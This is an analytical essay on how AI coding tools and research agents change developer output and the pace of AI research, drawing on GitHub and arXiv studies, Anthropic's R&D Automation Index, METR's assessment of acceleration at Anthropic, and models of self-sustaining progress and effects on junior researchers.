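Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI in private. Their estimates combine autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

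| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work of reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what that implies:

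Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is code and H is human checking, and all three start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases probably overstates how much of the gain is lost between the two. Demirer and colleagues could measure releases only for the small minority of people who had made some before. For Claude Code, the comparison of commits covers 17,346 adopters and the comparison of releases covers 2,800. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains in commits. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. If the people who made releases were more active than the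 rest, their commits therefore rose by less than 180%. The estimates also average percentage changes across people, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional.

Data on users support the same conclusion as data on releases, without this problem. The number of new apps rose in the Apple and Google app stores and in Google's browser extension store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but does not claim that usable software grew in proportion.

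Other estimates are much lower. According to *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%. The benefits went mainly to experienced developers. In a randomised trial that He and colleagues cite, however, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the tools of early 2025. The gains at He's company were smallest in old code, which may explain part of the difference.

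Machine learning researchers often write a program to run one experiment and never release it, so they can skip some of the checking that slows a software company. They still need chips for the experiment, time to interpret the result and reviewers for the paper, and an assistant that writes the code in an hour reduces none of these needs. No comparable study seems to follow machine learning researchers from code to experiment to published result, so the 30% is at best a rough guide to how much of a coding gain carries through to published research.

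### New authors

The studies of speed offer little evidence about entry into the field, because they compare people with their own past. The arXiv sample, as Renault and colleagues reconstructed it, includes only researchers with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. Demirer and colleagues exclude developers who made no commits in the weeks before adoption. Neither sample would include a student who wrote her first program with Copilot in 2023 and her first paper with ChatGPT in 2024.

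A rough test is whether the number of authors grew faster once the assistants arrived. Li and colleagues' figures imply that the number of active computer science authors on arXiv grew by about 23% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Growth from 2021 to 2025 was slower, at 19% a year, though it might have slowed further without the assistants, since the field was already large. Some of the recent growth may also come from researchers working faster, since faster researchers are active in more years.

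Matsui also found evidence against a wave of beginners. The return to solo work appeared among long-established authors as well as newcomers, and it remained after he allowed for changes in who was publishing. But it was largest among those with the fewest papers, some of whom may have been close to giving up. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, found larger gains for early-career researchers and for authors from countries whose languages are far from English. It suggests that when writing takes less effort, people may finish manuscripts they would otherwise have abandoned. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports a similar pattern in who uses AI assistance. Assistants may therefore help people stay in research who would otherwise have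 dropped out, and a count of first papers would miss this form of entry.

The same tools could also close a route into research. Most newcomers to computer science write their first paper with an established co-author, and they often do the coding, data cleaning and first draft, which a model can now do. Matsui warns that junior researchers learn by doing this work. In Hao's study of the natural sciences, teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members, against 2.89 in other teams. The gap in senior members was much smaller, at 3.58 against 4.01. Most of those papers used AI methods older than language models, and AI projects may suit small teams anyway. If the pattern holds for the assistants, a professor who gives the coding to a model to save a month also removes a task from which a first-year student would have learned the field.

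## Research agents that take over researchers' work

A coding assistant speeds up some steps of a project that a person still runs. A research agent, which is a language model with access to files, code and computers, receives a goal and carries out many of the steps by itself. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

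With frameworks, it was usually possible, at least in principle, to tell whether progress came from new people or faster ones, but agents make the two harder to distinguish. If a laboratory has 100 researchers and its agents do as much work again, the laboratory could count the agents as 100 extra researchers or say that its staff had become twice as fast.

### Added researchers or faster ones

The knowledge production function gives the same result for both descriptions. The number of effective researchers rises from 100 to 200, so new ideas multiply by 2^λ. With an illustrative λ of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess software, that is a factor of 1.32. The laboratory's accounts do differ, because a new employee costs a salary and an agent costs inference compute. If we weight research effort by spending, agents appear as growth in an input, but an employee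 who gets faster doesn't appear at all.

Cunningham and colleagues treat agents as added researchers. They write their effective number as

N = K · C^γ

where K is the amount of inference compute, C is the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) describes how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and set C equal to e raised to the index score. Older estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. A model one point higher on the index then does the work of 16% to 35% more copies of its predecessor. That range is rough, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

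Running more copies of an AI model and improving the model help research in somewhat different ways. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automates work across the economy, separates adding "digital workers" for tasks that AI can already do from extending the list of tasks it can do. Buying chips mostly adds workers. A research project needs all of its tasks done, so extra workers help less and less if AI still can't do some of them.

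Suppose agents in the imaginary field of 100 researchers and 1,000 chips do the work of another 100 people and need 200 of the chips to run.

| | 100 more people | Same people, twice as fast | Agents doing the work of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| People who choose problems | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| People who can review papers | up to 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Chips left for experiments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
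| Newcomers to train | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The formula counts agents as additional researchers, but a field that uses them looks more like the field whose researchers got faster, except that it has fewer chips for experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI, doubling the staff raises research effort by 26%, but by only 9% if it also takes a fifth of the chips away from experiments.

Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they had the same training. Suppose a model has 20 ideas for speeding up a program, and each copy tries five of them at random. Ten copies make 50 attempts and cover about 19 different ideas. Ten more copies add only about one. Agents can avoid this duplication by sharing a list of everything they have tried, which rival laboratories would not do, but they still have only 20 ideas to try.

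A test by METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, is consistent with this. Agents tried to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Contributors to the contest estimated that each 1% of extra speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found savings cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run and the human figure from interviews, so the comparison is only suggestive.

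New recruits also bring their own opinions about which problems matter. Anthropic's economic research team studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions. If agents only execute, the time people spend planning and checking limits the speedup, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If planning and checking take a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast agents can make it at most ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

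But agents may be learning to plan. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark compared decisions that people made during AI research with those Claude would have made. Claude models from 2025 did better than the person half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Decisions within a project are easier to score than the choice of project, so this result may not extend to the kind of judgement Howard showed when he picked out a rejected paper on super-convergence.

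### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, with none at AL5.

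Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. A comparison with tasks from January showed no rise in entirely new kinds of human work. This check is useful because the index would overstate automation if people had moved on to work it didn't cover.

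In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that an AI is rating work that AI did. Records also miss decisions that people don't write down, which probably include some of the most important ones.

The share of work that Claude leads does not measure speed, either. If every task took equal time and people spent no time on the 26% that Claude leads, they would get through 35% more work than before. Supervision takes time, which lowers that figure, while help with the other tasks raises it by an unknown amount.

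OpenAI's claim, also from September, is about what its system can do rather than how much of the work it does. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", though people still set the priorities. It defines such an intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

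Both companies judged their own systems, and the results of their published tests are mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but had low pass rates on complex debugging problems. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. Agents do much better at reproducing published results. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

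The best evidence on whether any of this has sped up progress comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks up to late October 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This may not conflict with Anthropic's report in September that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling, because 1.9 is slightly less than a doubling, one year is a short time over which to call a speedup sustained, and METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't released.

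METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considered this share very uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace of capability growth to about 1.7 times what it was. For ideas to arrive 1.7 times as fast, effective labour would have to grow almost fourfold if λ is 0.4, or double if λ is 3/4. Ideas have probably sped up more than that, because the capability growth METR measured also depends on training compute, whose growth did not accelerate.

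Most of this effect seems to come from researchers working faster. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions had played a small part so far. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

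Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but defended them for the same reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

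METR also gives two reasons why the estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest, and the baseline, growth between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow. The published evidence could also have led people to underestimate the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

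### When acceleration sustains itself

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain or the start of self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stops growing. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee such acceleration, since ideas may get harder to find faster than the agents improve.

They describe a loop with three links. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, better efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

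(returns to research) × (gain in effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points the Epoch index rises when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). This assumes that better algorithms help a model as much as an equal increase in compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning each point must add more than about 15% to research effort. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

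With returns of 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same rate only if research effort triples each time efficiency does. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so effort must grow by about 15% per index point, since seven gains of 15% multiply it by roughly three. Growth speeds up with every round if the gain per point is above 15%, and slows down if it is below 15% unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

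Nobody has measured how much each point of model capability raises researchers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what staff report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain for engineers. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun.

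The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. The table keeps their assumption that effort triples each year.

| Growth of efficiency a year | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 | over 40% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

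If Ho's tenfold guess is right, 9% would be enough, but that figure assumes that total research effort rises in proportion to researchers' productivity. If staff account for only a third of effort, as they do in Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3% a point. With both corrections, the gain is still short of the 7% needed.

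The formula for effective agents gives a rough check. It sets the gain in effort per point equal to γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference. To reach 15%, a laboratory would have to spend half of its research budget on running agents if γ is 0.3, and its whole budget if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for that share, but they believe that spending on inference is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

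A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. At 9% a point, each 1% of added efficiency leads to about 0.56% more effort, which adds another 0.56% of efficiency, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In the long run, and ignoring training compute, growth in the number of people and chips would produce more than twice as much progress as without the loop. METR's doubling is compatible with a process like this, in which progress would slow down again if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

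The gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides any increase within them. Anthropic's Slack polls may show such an increase, since staff reported about twice the gain with the newest internal model that they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than four and a half points ahead, that doubling exceeds 15% a point. This calculation rests on very weak evidence and again counts only staff. The 15% test also leaves out a second loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

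METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes there are no bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

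Acceleration could stall if AI helps with only part of the problem. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to it can more than double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some processes also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

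Computing power could limit progress even if agents can work on everything. If most new algorithms help only in larger training runs, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would discover methods it couldn't use. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their computing budgets were growing and they looked for methods that suited larger runs. With a fixed budget, they or their agents might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do.

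The obstacles need not be technical. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Openings for beginners

A laboratory that adds agents instead of people saves time at first because it has no newcomers to train. OpenAI uses the word "intern" for an agent that can handle a well-defined, supervised task lasting a few days, the kind of task research groups usually give to first-year students.

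Some evidence suggests that fewer beginners will get that chance. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI in the natural sciences had about a third fewer junior members than other teams, though most of that AI was of older kinds. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that people with more expertise got more work out of each instruction, which gives laboratories a reason to hand their agents to experienced staff. If the January comparison is right, people at Anthropic also haven't been taking up entirely new kinds of work as agents took over old ones, so it isn't clear where a beginner would now start.

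The most quoted forecast, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's claim that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, is weaker evidence. When journalists asked whether the company's usage data supported the claim, its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, answered, "We don't know," according to Claims Journal (2025).

However, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year up to 2025, while coding tools were spreading. If checking is the new bottleneck, laboratories should also want more people who can check, and they will have to train some of them. Agents could even bring in outsiders who can't program but can tell an agent what to do. But the staff figures end before agents led much of the work, and they don't show how many of the new employees were beginners. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, which would show directly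 how many beginners they employ.

Any effect on the supply of experienced researchers would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 100 of them, a tenth leave each year, and ten beginners replace them. If laboratories halve the number of openings, the field has about 80 experienced researchers after five years and 67 after ten. No single laboratory has much reason to prevent this, because it can hire experienced people from the others. The loss would matter little if agents had learned by then to choose good problems. If they still only executed other people's plans, the field would have far more agents and a third fewer people able to direct them.
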